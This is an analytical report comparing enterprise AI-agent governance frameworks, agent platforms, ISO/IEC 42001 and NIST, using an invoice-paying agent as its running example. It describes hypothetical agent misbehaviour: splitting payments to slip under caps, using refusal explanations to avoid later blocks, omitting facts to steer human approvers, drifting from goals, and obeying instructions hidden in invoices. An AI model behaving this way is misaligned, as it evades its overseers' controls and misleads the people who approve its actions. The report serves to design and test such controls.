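The firms disagree about how much to trust an agent's own explanation. KPMG wants agents to reveal their intermediate steps and assumptions, and Forrester wants companies to log reasoning steps. Bain would govern agents at the points where they interact with other systems, because it thinks their reasoning can't be inspected. Info-Tech argues that an agent's account of its behaviour is as unreliable as anything else it produces, so companies should log every tool call independently.

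Bain and Info-Tech are right that an agent's explanation does not prove what it did. The invoice agent can write that it matched an invoice to a purchase order when no such order exists, and a reviewer can only confirm the match by checking the order system. The explanation may still help the reviewer decide which invoices to check first.

Human approval can also fail, because busy staff may start to skip even easy review steps, as PwC's *Unlocking value with AI agents* acknowledges. The paper suggests training, as well as comparing human decisions with the agent's. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for technology and media, says organisations should regularly audit human oversight to check that it still works.

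The table compares the public guidance of Bain, Forrester and the Big Four.

| How common | Control | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs | Human approval for high-stakes actions | Bain, Forrester, KPMG, de Boer (PwC), EY, Deloitte |
| Recurs | Monitoring and an audit trail | Bain, Forrester, KPMG, PwC, EY, Deloitte |
| Recurs | Minimal permissions | Bain, Forrester, KPMG, PwC, EY |
| Recurs | A register of agents | Bain, Forrester, KPMG, Acciarri and Sullivan (PwC) |
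| Recurs | A way to stop the agent | Bain, Forrester, KPMG, EY |
| Recurs | Simulated attacks or other adversarial tests | Forrester, KPMG, PwC, EY |
| Appears once | Verifying the agent's reports against the systems it touched | Bain |
| Appears once | A switch that the agent can't interfere with | KPMG |
| Appears once | Reconstructing a randomly chosen transaction across systems | Acciarri and Sullivan (PwC) |
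| Appears once | Watching for decisions just under an approval limit | de Boer (PwC) |
| Appears once | Testing for reward hacking | EY |
| Missing | A regular audit of whether approvers still catch errors | None of the six, though IMDA does |
| Missing | A maximum time for stopping an agent | None |
| Missing | A count of losses with and without the control | None |

Many of the controls that appear only once are more demanding than the ones that recur, probably because demanding controls are easier to fail. Anyone can add "monitoring" to a list, and almost any company can claim to do it, but a company could fail to reconstruct a random payment in front of an auditor.

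### Thresholds with no numbers

PwC gives one of the few actual figures. In its example of an agent that handles airline tickets, a person must approve any refund above $200. Even this limit is only a suggestion, but a reviewer could test it in a minute by requesting a refund of $201.

The other frameworks usually don't give specific thresholds. In de Boer's examples, an agent needs approval if financial exposure exceeds "X", and triggers a review if it overrides a checking agent more than "X" times in 24 hours. KPMG tells companies to set measurable thresholds for accuracy, repeatability, safety, fairness and privacy, but suggests none. EY recommends tolerance bands without saying how wide they should be. EY's *Why agentic AI governance needs real-time trust layers* does say that 98% accuracy isn't enough for critical work such as finance. An agent that handles 500 invoices a month would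 get ten wrong at that rate, which supports EY's claim, but EY doesn't say what rate would be enough.

Consultancies have a decent excuse for leaving the blanks, because they can't set limits for companies they don't know. A $1,000 limit might suit a manufacturer and be far too high for a café, so a single number for everyone would probably be a bad one. The blanks also bring in business, and Info-Tech refers readers with questions about execution to its analysts.

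A framework can be testable without setting one number for every company. Bain's requirement for a tested kill switch and KPMG's rule that an agent can't interfere with its own shutdown don't need a number. Where the number has to vary by company, a framework could require each company to write down its own limit, record how often the agent crosses it and explain any change. The company would then have at least one standard it could fail to meet.

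### How a maturity score works

Unlike the checklists, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) gives companies a score. It uses McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Model, which has five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and agentic AI governance and controls. The last dimension is new in 2026. Each company falls at one of four levels, from basic practices to a comprehensive and proactive programme.

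McKinsey produces the scores by surveying people with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, and comparing their answers with the model. The previous edition, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, had four dimensions divided into 21 parts and used a scale from 0 to 4. An average score of 2 on that scale meant that companies were still integrating practices such as defined risk indicators, data quality guidelines and incident response plans.

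All of those are things a company has or does. A company with an excellent incident response plan gets credit for it even if it has an incident every week. A small firm with one agent, a hard limit on payments and no AI strategy would score badly even if the agent had never lost it any money. Many of the people answering are also in effect grading their own work, which gives them some reason to be generous.

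An average can also hide a low score on the dimension that matters most. Suppose a company scores 3 on four of the dimensions and 1 on agent controls. With equal weights, its overall score is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.6, which is above the 2026 survey average of 2.3. A board that sees only the overall score may conclude that the invoice agent is well controlled.

McKinsey asks about incidents in a separate question. The share of organisations reporting them stayed at about 8% while the average maturity score rose from 2.0. These figures don't show whether maturity helps, because companies were also using more AI. To find out, McKinsey would need to follow the same companies over time and compare their losses with how much work they gave to AI.

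A maturity score is still a reasonable way for a company to find areas it has neglected. De Boer's PwC article has a simpler test that may be as useful, and a company can do it in one meeting, without a survey. The company asks whether everyone would know at once who was accountable if an agent made a seriously wrong decision tomorrow.

### Weak and strong evidence for the invoice agent

A company can cite a written shutdown procedure or a timed shutdown drill to support the statement "we can stop the agent", but only the drill shows that anyone can. *Scaling agentic AI*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, calls more generally for "visible, testable and enforceable controls in production" and for rehearsed intervention.

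The next table applies this to six common controls, assuming the company has added the $2,000 daily limit on payments made without approval.

| Control | What a reviewer would ask | Weakest evidence that might pass | Strongest evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Can the agent do anything it doesn't need to do? | A signed access review | An attempt, with the agent's own credentials, to change a supplier's bank details |
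| Payment limits | Can many small payments get past the cap? | A page in the finance manual | Three $900 invoices in one day, to see whether the software holds the third |
| Human approval | Do approvers catch bad invoices? | The approver's name on a chart | Fake invoices planted among real ones over three months, with the share caught |
| Defence against hidden instructions | Can an invoice redirect a payment? | A line in the prompt telling the agent to ignore such instructions | Hundreds of booby-trapped invoices, each run several times, with a count of wrong payments |
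| Audit trail | Can the company explain any payment? | A policy of keeping logs | Payments picked at random from the bank statement, each traced back to the original email |
| Shutdown | How quickly do payments stop? | A written procedure | An unannounced drill while the agent is busy, timed until the last payment stops |

The audit trail test adapts a question from Acciarri and Sullivan, who ask whether a company could reconstruct any transaction an auditor picked. An auditor who picks payments from the bank statement can find ones missing from the agent's log, which is impossible if the sample comes from the log itself.

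Managers are more likely to resist the test of human approval than any other, because it checks their staff as well as the software. But without it, a company can't tell a careful approver from one who clicks "yes" 200 times a day, because both leave the same record.

Strong evidence costs money, and not every agent needs it. For an agent that only summarises invoices for a person to read, a signed access review and a quick check of the settings may be enough. KPMG, PwC and EY all recommend matching the controls to the risk, which is sensible as long as the company doesn't rate an agent as low-risk to avoid the work.

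A good test result also goes out of date when the agent changes. Info-Tech cites a report of a credit agent that began skipping income checks in 20% to 30% of cases, without triggering an alarm, after a few minor changes to its prompt and tools. Thorough testing before those changes would have covered only the earlier version of the agent. The tests in the right-hand column therefore need repeating after each change to the model, prompt or tools, which is much more practical if software can run most of them.

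## What agent platforms can enforce and record

Software can run many of the controls as well as the tests. Bain notes that the large platforms now bundle the control stack. A company that builds its agents on one of these platforms therefore often gets a checklist too, which covers what the product can do.

### How product features become a checklist

Microsoft (2025) describes its product Agent 365 as a control plane with five capabilities: a registry, access control, visualisation, interoperability and security. Microsoft says the product's screens include a searchable list of agents, tiles with agent counts and a map of how the agents connect.

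A risk manager can copy those numbers into a monthly report in a few minutes. Counting the invoices an agent paid wrongly takes far longer, because someone has to compare payments with purchase orders and perhaps phone suppliers. So the report will probably consist mostly of numbers the platform already displays. After a year of such reports, managers may come to consider an agent well controlled if it has a registry entry, an owner and a place on the map.

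Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* is even closer to a ready-made checklist. It recommends six steps: give each agent an identity, register the tools and services it may contact, write access policies, set up content filters, write rules in plain language, and deploy a *gateway*, a checkpoint for the agent's traffic. The order is sensible, and every step uses a Google product. A company could complete all six without deciding who may stop the agent or finding out whether its approvers catch bad invoices.

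The same list of products includes "token management policies", which cap the agents' computing bill. As with Bain's limit on spending, a company could tick a box marked "spending limit" without capping any payments the agents make.

Other firms then turn platform features into items on their own lists. *Configure policy engine for AgentCore gateway*, from the security software company Trend Micro, tells Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers to attach a policy engine, the component that applies rules, to their agent gateway. This is good advice, and software can automatically check whether customers have followed it. However, AWS also lets them attach an engine that blocks nothing, which a check for attachment alone would not detect.

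### One payment from registration to log

Suppose a company hosts an agent on Google's Agent Runtime. A supplier emails an invoice for $900, and the agent sets out to pay it.

The agent first needs a registry entry. Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* explains that anything deployed on Agent Runtime gets one automatically. On Cloud Run, a more general Google hosting service, developers must declare that their software is an agent. If the agent doesn't support A2A, a protocol that agents use to describe their skills, the automatic entry omits its web address, identity and skills. Registration records that the agent exists but doesn't test whether it can do its job, such as reading invoices.

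Google gives the agent a unique ID and a digital certificate, and renews the certificate every 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*. Google ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, so a thief who copies a token can't use it from another computer. This is strong evidence of which agent sent a request, but not of why the agent sent it. An agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction in an invoice still has a valid certificate.

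An engineer can also switch off the protection against stolen tokens by accident. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* strongly discourages disabling this protection, because doing so leaves the agent open to credential theft. Yet the sample code in Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* includes the setting that disables it, with a link to the opt-out instructions. There may be a technical reason, but an engineer who copies the sample will deploy an agent without a protection that Google describes as on by default.

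When the agent calls the payment tool, the gateway intercepts the call and checks whether an access policy lets the agent use it. It then looks the tool up in the registry. If no policy matches, the gateway refuses the call, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*. A company can grant access to one tool and refuse another only if the traffic uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools, because the gateway can't read tool details in other web traffic. The invoice agent needs the payment tool to do its job, so this check allows the call whether the invoice is genuine or forged.

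AWS and Google differ on the next check, the payment cap. AWS uses Cedar, a language for writing access rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a tool that may refund $500 or less, then gives a rule that permits a refund only if the amount is below 500. A refund of exactly $500 therefore meets the written requirement but fails the rule. This mistake is harmless in a teaching example, but a similar one in the other direction could allow payments that the company's policy forbids, and a reviewer would probably find it only by testing the exact limit. AWS also has a mathematical tool that finds rules that conflict, allow everything or can never apply, but it would not normally catch this mistake because the rule is logically consistent.

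AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes information from a user's login, which the model can't alter, from information the model supplies when it calls a tool. The invoice agent supplies the payment amount itself. A cap on payments still works, because the amount the agent requests is the amount that leaves the account. But if the agent also fills in a field marked "approved by finance", it can satisfy a rule that requires approval whether or not finance approved the payment.

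Besides access policies, Google offers a check by a second language model, which judges each proposed tool call against the user's request, the conversation so far and rules in plain English. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* suggests using this check to verify approvals before an agent submits an invoice, and to enforce strict dollar thresholds. AWS calls natural language "too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure". It lets a language model draft Cedar rules from plain English, but then checks the drafts mathematically.

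AWS has the better argument on dollar thresholds. A Cedar rule, like other conventional code, gives the same result for the same request every time, while a language model's output may vary. Google's judge is more useful for checks that can't be written as a simple comparison, such as whether a tool call is relevant to the user's request. It might well stop an invoice agent from forwarding the finance team's emails to a stranger, but a forged invoice is harder to catch because paying it looks very much like the agent's job.

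The $900 invoice needs no human approval, but an invoice for $1,200 would. AWS and Google document only two results for their rules, "allow" and "deny", so the company has to build the step for human approval itself, in the agent's workflow or the payment software. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable format for an agent's rules that includes escalation to a person as a third result, which suits payments better.

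Explaining a refusal can also show an agent how to avoid the next one. Google's judge returns a readable explanation to the agent so that the agent can tell the user what happened. An agent told that it was refused because the amount exceeded $1,000 can keep later amounts within that limit.

If the payment passes every check, the gateway forwards it. The platform doesn't compare the invoice with a delivery record or confirm that the bank account belongs to the supplier unless the company has built those checks into the payment tool. The accounting software and the bank are the last places to stop a bad payment.

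### What the log leaves out

Google's logs show both the agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf, but only the agent when it acts on its own authority. The invoice agent responds to a mailbox, so its log entries may well show only the agent.

Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows a sample entry for a refund. The entry records the tool, the verdict, a one-sentence reason and the number of tokens (fragments of text) the judge processed, 1,859. It doesn't record the refund's amount or recipient. An auditor would have to find those in another system and match the two records, which is much easier if both carry the same reference number, as Koch and Wellbrock recommend.

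Logs of an agent's runs may also leave out its approved set-up. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) compares five tools for monitoring AI applications. All five trace what happened in a run, but none has a built-in way to set an approved version of the whole configuration, including prompts, models, tools and policies, as a baseline. Without one, an auditor may know what the agent did but not whether it was running the configuration that the risk team approved. Quessadda-Vial, who works at PwC, proposes a model to fill this gap.

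Test modes cause a more basic confusion, because their logs contain refusals that never took effect. Google and AWS both let a company try out rules on real traffic without blocking anything, which is a sensible way to find a rule that would block too much, such as half the month's invoices. AWS lets the company set this mode separately for each rule and for the whole policy engine. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* shows a sample list of policies in which one has the status "ACTIVE" but the enforcement mode "LOG_ONLY", so it blocks nothing. If the company has set the whole engine to log only, no rule blocks anything, whatever the list of policies shows.

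Even a genuine screenshot of an active payment cap is therefore poor evidence. The reviewer needs to see all three settings, or can test the cap by submitting an invoice for $1,001.

### What is on by default, and for which agents

The table compares four platforms. The IBM row relies on *The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane* (Sure, 2026), which surveys how large software companies are building governance into their products.

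| Platform | Main controls | On by default | Agents built elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Registry, identity with a named sponsor, access and data protection policies, activity logs | With a licence, agents from Microsoft's own building tools join the registry | Administrators can register them, but some may lack a Microsoft identity |
| Google Agent Platform | Registry, identity, gateway, content filters, language-model judge | Agent Runtime agents join the registry; the gateway refuses calls that no policy allows | Manual registration; a gateway for other clouds is in limited preview |
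| AWS AgentCore | Gateway, identity, Cedar rules on tools and amounts, logs | Once attached, the policy engine refuses calls that no rule permits | Covered when their tool calls go through the gateway |
| IBM watsonx.governance | A map that links AI systems to policies, risks, controls and legal requirements | Sure mentions none | The map spans several platforms |

IBM's map could help a company find out which law applies to which agent, but the company could still need something else, such as a gateway, to stop a payment.

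Features described as "on by default" usually work only once the company has bought and connected the product. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, or comes in a $99 bundle, according to Syskit, which publishes guides to Microsoft governance. Agents made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Foundry then appear in the registry automatically, and a company can add others through a programming interface, according to a post on DEV Community. Microsoft retired the registry pages in Entra, its identity product, on 1 May 2026 and moved them to Agent 365, as Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) explains, so a checklist written before then could send a reviewer to a page that no longer exists.

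Google's gateway has similar conditions. An August version of Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* said that Google's own hosting services route agent traffic through the gateway automatically, but in the set-up guide, developers name the gateway when they deploy an agent. The language-model judge needs separate set-up, works in eight regions in the United States and Europe, and doesn't support models that stream their answers word by word.

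The judge also requires Google's Agent Identity, which the developer chooses at deployment. An agent without it uses a default account, and the screen for writing plain-language policies omits that agent without warning. A manager who sees a policy beside every agent on that screen could easily conclude that all the company's agents are covered. The registry might still list the missing agent, so the two lists are worth comparing.

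A platform can list an agent built elsewhere without controlling it. Google requires a company to manually register any agent that runs on another company's platform, according to Google Cloud's *Register agents*. Microsoft promotes Agent 365 as a single way to govern agents wherever they were built. But Advania's *Agent 365*, a practitioner's review of Microsoft's early demonstrations, predicted that the inventory would include outside agents with no Microsoft identity. Frontier points out that a product can list AI across a whole company but control only part of it.

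AWS's gateway covers outside agents more easily in one respect, because its rules apply to every action that goes through it, however the developer built the agent, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. But if somebody has also given the invoice agent a password for the bank's website, the agent can pay there and bypass the gateway and its rules. A reviewer should therefore look for other ways the agent can make payments before reading the gateway's rules.

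### Five tests that ordinary rules can fail

Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* proposes five tests, most of which involve an agent that breaks no rule at any single step. The tests are thought experiments, and Forrester doesn't report results for any named product. A company could still run versions of them on its own agents.

*Intent preservation* is about whether a rule still achieves its purpose. Forrester imagines a company that caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five payments of $1,000. This can happen without a fraudster, since the agent may just be trying to finish the job.

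The cap only checks that each payment is at most $1,000, so all five payments pass. A daily limit would block any payment that takes the day's total above $2,000. The company could also allow only one payment per invoice. The table shows the effect of adding either rule to the cap.

| Payment requested | Cap only | Cap and daily limit | Cap and one payment per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
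| Second $1,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Third $1,000 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Fourth $1,000 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Fifth $1,000 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Total paid | $5,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Both additions need a record of earlier payments, which a Cedar rule doesn't have. AWS designed Cedar to give identical requests the same decision regardless of the state of the system. This makes the rules fast and easy to analyse, but a rule that allows one payment will also allow a fifth identical one. The company has to keep the running total somewhere else, such as in the payment tool.

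AWS does keep a running total in a separate service for agents that make purchases. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, a developer opens a session with an optional budget, such as $100 for an hour, and the service refuses further payments once the agent has spent it. This is the right kind of limit for a split payment, but a new session could come with a new budget, so the company also has to control who can open one. The service is still in preview. Its design suits tiny payments for online services in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Technical deep dive* (2026), whereas most suppliers will want a bank transfer.

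*Aggregation awareness* applies the same idea to information. An agent that is allowed to look up individual customer records could retrieve 200 of them, one authorised query at a time, and compile them into a database that no employee would be allowed to export. The invoice agent could do this with suppliers' bank details.

In Forrester's example of *cross-agent awareness*, a company limits contact with each customer to one message a day. Five agents each obey the limit, but the customer gets five messages. Similarly, five invoice agents, each with its own daily limit of $2,000, can together pay out $10,000 a day without approval. Preventing this requires a counter that all the agents share.

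*Oversight integrity* concerns what the approver sees. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier to a procurement manager, citing the lowest price, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves, and the log shows that a named person approved at the right time. A company can reduce this risk by filling the approval screen directly from its supplier records instead of from the agent's summary, but it still has to decide in advance which facts an approver needs.

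In the fifth test, *goal preservation*, a user asks for the cheapest cloud hosting that meets the company's requirements. The agent gradually gives more weight to speed and recommends a provider that costs 40% more. Google's judge compares an agent's actions with the user's request, but it evaluates tool calls, and a recommendation may be only text, so the user would probably have to notice the higher price.

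### What vendors offer and what it costs

Forrester describes six approaches to these problems and says the cases remain unsolved, but the first approach does solve Forrester's own version of the split-payment case.

In that approach, a person draws the whole process in advance and the agent works inside it. The software ties each payment to an invoice number and permits only one payment per number. This rule is robust and easy to test because it doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's plan. But somebody has to foresee every legitimate case. If a supplier wants a 30% deposit and the balance on delivery, the rule would block the second payment, so the company may prefer to cap the total paid on each invoice. The limit also depends on trustworthy invoice numbers, because the software would allow a separate payment for each number that the agent makes up or a fraudster supplies.

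Other vendors' platforms write the plan for the agent, check it against policy and give the agent one approved step at a time. Forrester objects that the customer paid for an agent that could plan and now has "a glorified function call". The restriction may be acceptable for invoices, since few finance directors want an agent to improvise payments, but it suits research and customer complaints poorly because nobody can script those steps in advance.

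A less restrictive option is to let the agent plan but have software inspect the plan before the agent acts. The software can block the plan, send it to a person or narrow what the agent may do. If the plan lists five payments to one supplier, a reviewer can see the split before any money moves. This only works if the agent sticks to its plan, and the reviewer can't see the split in advance if the agent decides on each payment as it goes. Forrester also notes that converting plans into a standard form is difficult.

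Gateways like those of AWS and Google approve or refuse each tool call, but they don't restrict what the agent plans. They work well when a single forbidden action would do the damage, such as changing a supplier's bank details, but badly when the damage comes from many permitted actions. Identity controls have a similar weakness. Microsoft Entra gives an agent an identity and a human sponsor, and the company can then restrict what the agent can access. But Forrester says identity controls in general don't govern what an agent does with its access.

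The last approach is to monitor a running agent and stop it when it departs from its usual pattern. This could catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. But it may stop the agent too late, because the software has to detect unusual behaviour first, and that behaviour could be the first two or three payments.

Forrester advises companies to combine controls on credentials with controls on plans or behaviour, since no vendor covers everything. For the invoice agent, though, the cheapest useful combination is probably a gateway that limits the agent to the payment tool and a payment tool that records what it has already paid.

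### When the agent belongs to someone else

All of these approaches need information from the agent or control over its access to the money, and an agent bought from a vendor may offer neither. Forrester says the buyer gets limits on what the agent can do and claims about how it behaves. The buyer does not control the code, instructions or tests, and may not be able to observe the agent's plan, its individual actions or the path it took.

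Suppose the company replaces its own invoice agent with one from an accounting software firm. The new agent runs on the firm's servers, calls a model through the firm's account and pays through the firm's bank connection. The company may see only the invoices that go in and the payments that come out. A payment cap requires the amount before the money moves, and a running total requires every earlier payment. Google's judge has to intercept the traffic between the agent and its model, which now stays within the software firm.

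The company can still add the agent to its registry. In Microsoft's registry, the entry would include details such as the agent's name, the platform it was built on, its permissions and when the system last saw it. This record is useful because a company can't ask anyone about an agent it has forgotten. But on the dashboard, the agent may look much like one whose every payment the company checks against its own rules.

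Forrester thinks the market could correct some of this. If control planes gave lower trust ratings and tighter restrictions to agents whose plans are hidden, the agents' makers would have a reason to reveal those plans. A large buyer could already ask for a contract that requires visible plans and sends payments through the buyer's gateway, but a small buyer will probably have to accept the product as it is.

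Even a small company controls its own bank account, though. It could open a separate account for the agent, top it up to $2,000 each morning, refuse an overdraft and pay the larger, approved invoices from another account. This would be a nuisance in a busy week, but the agent couldn't spend more than the balance however it split the payments, and the software firm wouldn't have to reveal anything.

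## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework require by comparison

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work with AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes a way to find and handle the risks of an AI system. Neither specifies that the company should give its invoice agent a separate bank account or limit how much the agent can pay out in a day. Both came out in 2023, when few companies had agents that could make payments. Forrester and other publishers match their own lists to both documents, so buyers need to know how much "aligned with ISO and NIST" guarantees about a product.

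### Seven clauses and 38 controls

The main requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) are in clauses 4 to 10, which fill only about a dozen pages. They follow three short clauses on scope, references and definitions.

| Clause | What the company must do | What it might mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Decide what the management system covers and whose needs count | The company decides whether the agent is in scope at all |
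| 5 Leadership | Get senior backing, write an AI policy, assign responsibilities | A named finance manager answers for the agent |
| 6 Planning | Assess and treat AI risks, assess effects on people, set objectives, plan changes | The team lists forged invoices as a risk and chooses the $1,000 cap |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Approvers learn what a forged invoice looks like |
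| 8 Operation | Put the plans into effect and repeat the assessments | An engineer switches on the cap, and the team looks again after a model update |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure, audit internally, report to management | The company chooses what to count, such as late payments |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Somebody finds out how a $1,400 payment got through |

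A company that already has an ISO certificate for quality or information security will recognise this structure, because ISO uses the same clause numbers and much of the same wording in all its management system standards. The company can extend its existing internal audits and document control to AI.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). They cover areas such as the AI policy, data quality, event logs and suppliers. Annex B adds 25 pages of guidance on applying them.

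Annex A is a reference list of controls, though people sometimes treat it as a compulsory checklist. The company first assesses its AI risks and decides which controls it needs to treat them. It then compares these controls with Annex A, in case it has overlooked any, and writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls and gives a reason for including or leaving out each one. It may also add controls of its own. Saxton (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, sums up these requirements as a duty to treat AI risks and justify the controls chosen.

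An auditor can reject a poor reason, but the process starts from the company's own view of its risks. A customer who wants to know about the invoice agent will therefore learn more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate, and can check the statement for anything about payments.

### What the auditor does and what the certificate means

Certifiers of management systems follow a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company runs its system as documented, by interviewing staff, watching them work and sampling records. Dhiman reports that the certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The surveillance audits are shorter and don't cover everything.

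That timetable works better for checking policies than for checking agents. If the company launches its invoice agent a month after the stage 2 audit, outside auditors might not look at it for most of a year, and might then sample a different system. In the meantime, the company could change the agent's model and add two tools.

Certifiers had no official rules specific to AI until July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. ISO (2025) then published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general requirements for certifiers. According to IEC (2025), the new rules help certifiers show that they are competent, consistent and reliable. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. BSI has an interest in this market because it is a certifier, but the point is fair. An experienced information security auditor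 may never have seen an agent split a payment. ISO/IEC 42006 should make such an auditor more likely to ask good questions, but it doesn't add a test that the agent has to pass.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certifier examined the organisation's AI management system, within a stated scope, and concluded that it met the standard's requirements. The certificate gives no assurance that the invoice agent pays the right people. On its sales page, ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

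The scope can also be smaller than a buyer expects. Under the standard's definitions, if the management system covers one division, "organization" means that division and "top management" means the people who run it. So the top management commitment that clause 5 requires may come from the head of that division.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, looked at what an audit result leaves out. They split clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions and applied them to an invented operator of self-driving vehicles. About 90% of the answers conformed to the standard. The researchers then scored how well the evidence showed that each practice was in regular use, monitored and improving, and only 34% of the conforming answers reached their "high assurance" category. With other reasonable definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. Because the operator is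 invented, these figures can't show how often real companies pass with weak evidence. They do show that the standard allows this, since an answer can satisfy an auditor while providing little information about the vehicle. Surve and colleagues also stress that conformity doesn't validate the system's safety or security.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's framework is free, and a company can adopt it without notifying anyone. It has four functions. *Govern* covers policies, culture and responsibilities, and supports the other three. *Map* means describing what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing the system and tracking the risks found. *Manage* means deciding which risks to deal with first, acting on them and planning for incidents.

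For the invoice agent, the company might map the risk that a forged invoice gets through, measure how many forgeries the agent pays in a test, and manage the result by lowering the cap. NIST divides the functions into 72 outcomes, each describing a condition the company should bring about. One of the better ones, under Measure, is that the company documents any risks it won't or can't measure, which most commercial checklists don't require.

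NIST does not certify anyone against the framework and has not set up a scheme for others to do so. A company that claims to follow the framework is describing its own work, perhaps with a consultant's help, and two companies can make the same claim after very different amounts of effort.

In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, which the Texas law mentions. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions in it, each tied to one of the four functions. The profile applies much more directly to the invoice agent than the main framework does, because it describes prompt injection through material that the system retrieves, such as a doctored invoice.

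The profile is also more specific than the ISO standard about hallucinations, the false statements a model makes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, compares the two on this point. NIST's profile identifies the problem and recommends technical safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 never mentions it, and the nearest control only requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify its systems. Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for the company behind AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for agents, so they benefit if readers find the older documents vague, but this difference is easy to confirm in the texts.

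The same report predicts that American courts will pay more attention to NIST's framework than to ISO/IEC 42001 when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. It argues that courts and claimants prefer free public documents, especially from a government body, and have rarely relied on ISO's information security standard. This is a forecast, but it gives a company a reason to read the NIST framework even if its customers ask only for the ISO certificate.

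### Looking for the missing daily limit

Suppose the company caps each payment at $1,000 but doesn't limit the total, and a fraudster sends ten invoices for $900 each. Would either document have required anyone to notice the gap beforehand?

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company first has a chance to notice the split-invoice problem in the clause 6 risk assessment. If someone on the team thinks of it, the company has to consider a treatment. But if the team writes down only "the agent pays a large forged invoice", the cap is a reasonable treatment, and the company can justify it in the statement of applicability. The comparison with Annex A won't reveal the problem, because none of the 38 controls is about payment limits. The control on verification might not reveal it either, because the company chooses its own tests, and a test with one invoice for $1,001 would show the cap working.

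Clause 8 gives the auditor more scope to question the cap. The company must put its risk treatments into effect and verify that they are effective, so an auditor could ask how anyone knows that the cap limits losses. But the standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which the company carried out its planned activities and achieved its planned results. If the planned result was "no unapproved payment above $1,000", the cap would count as fully effective even if the agent made ten unapproved payments of $900.

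Clause 10 fits the case awkwardly even after the fraud, because it deals with nonconformities, or failures to meet a requirement, and none of the ten payments broke a requirement. Any sensible finance department would investigate anyway, and the $9,000 loss ought to lead to a new risk assessment, but both would come after the money was gone.

NIST's framework comes somewhat closer. One of its Measure outcomes is that the company regularly looks for unanticipated and emerging risks as well as known ones. A team that did this properly might well try a batch of small invoices, but following the framework is voluntary.

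Koch and Wellbrock point out that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework explain what to govern but not where in the software to check an approval threshold. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds that the main frameworks set objectives without prescribing how to govern an agent while it runs.

According to Koch and Wellbrock, a rule belongs in the running software if the software can observe the event before it happens, the rule is clear enough to apply automatically, and there is still time to step in. They also ask whether the company could later reconstruct what happened from its records, which matters most for rules that fail one of the first three conditions. A daily limit meets all three because the payment tool receives each request before the money leaves and can easily add up the payments. "Pay only for work of acceptable quality"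 is too unclear to apply automatically, so a person has to judge it. A company could check its whole statement of applicability this way in an afternoon, and would probably find several rules that exist only in documents but could be software settings.

The commercial frameworks do better on this one gap. De Boer's PwC article warns about repeated decisions just below an approval limit, and Forrester's split-payment example is almost the same. Neither can oblige the company to act, but someone who reads either will at least know about the problem.

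### The documents side by side

The table compares both documents with the public guidance from Bain, McKinsey, Forrester and the Big Four.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | Commercial frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | An organisation's management system, within a stated scope | An AI system in its setting, and the organisation's handling of its risks | Mostly the agent and the software around it; McKinsey scores the organisation |
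| Who may change the text | ISO and IEC's member bodies, through a committee, probably about every five years | NIST, every few years | The firm that wrote it, at any time |
| Agent-specific content | Hardly any | None in the main text; the profile covers some risks that agents share | Most of the content |
| Required testing | The company must test but sets its own pass mark | NIST recommends tests without pass marks | Firms recommend tests, usually without pass marks |
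| Proof accepted | Documents, records and interviews, which an outside auditor samples | The company's own account | Whatever the company or its adviser accepts |
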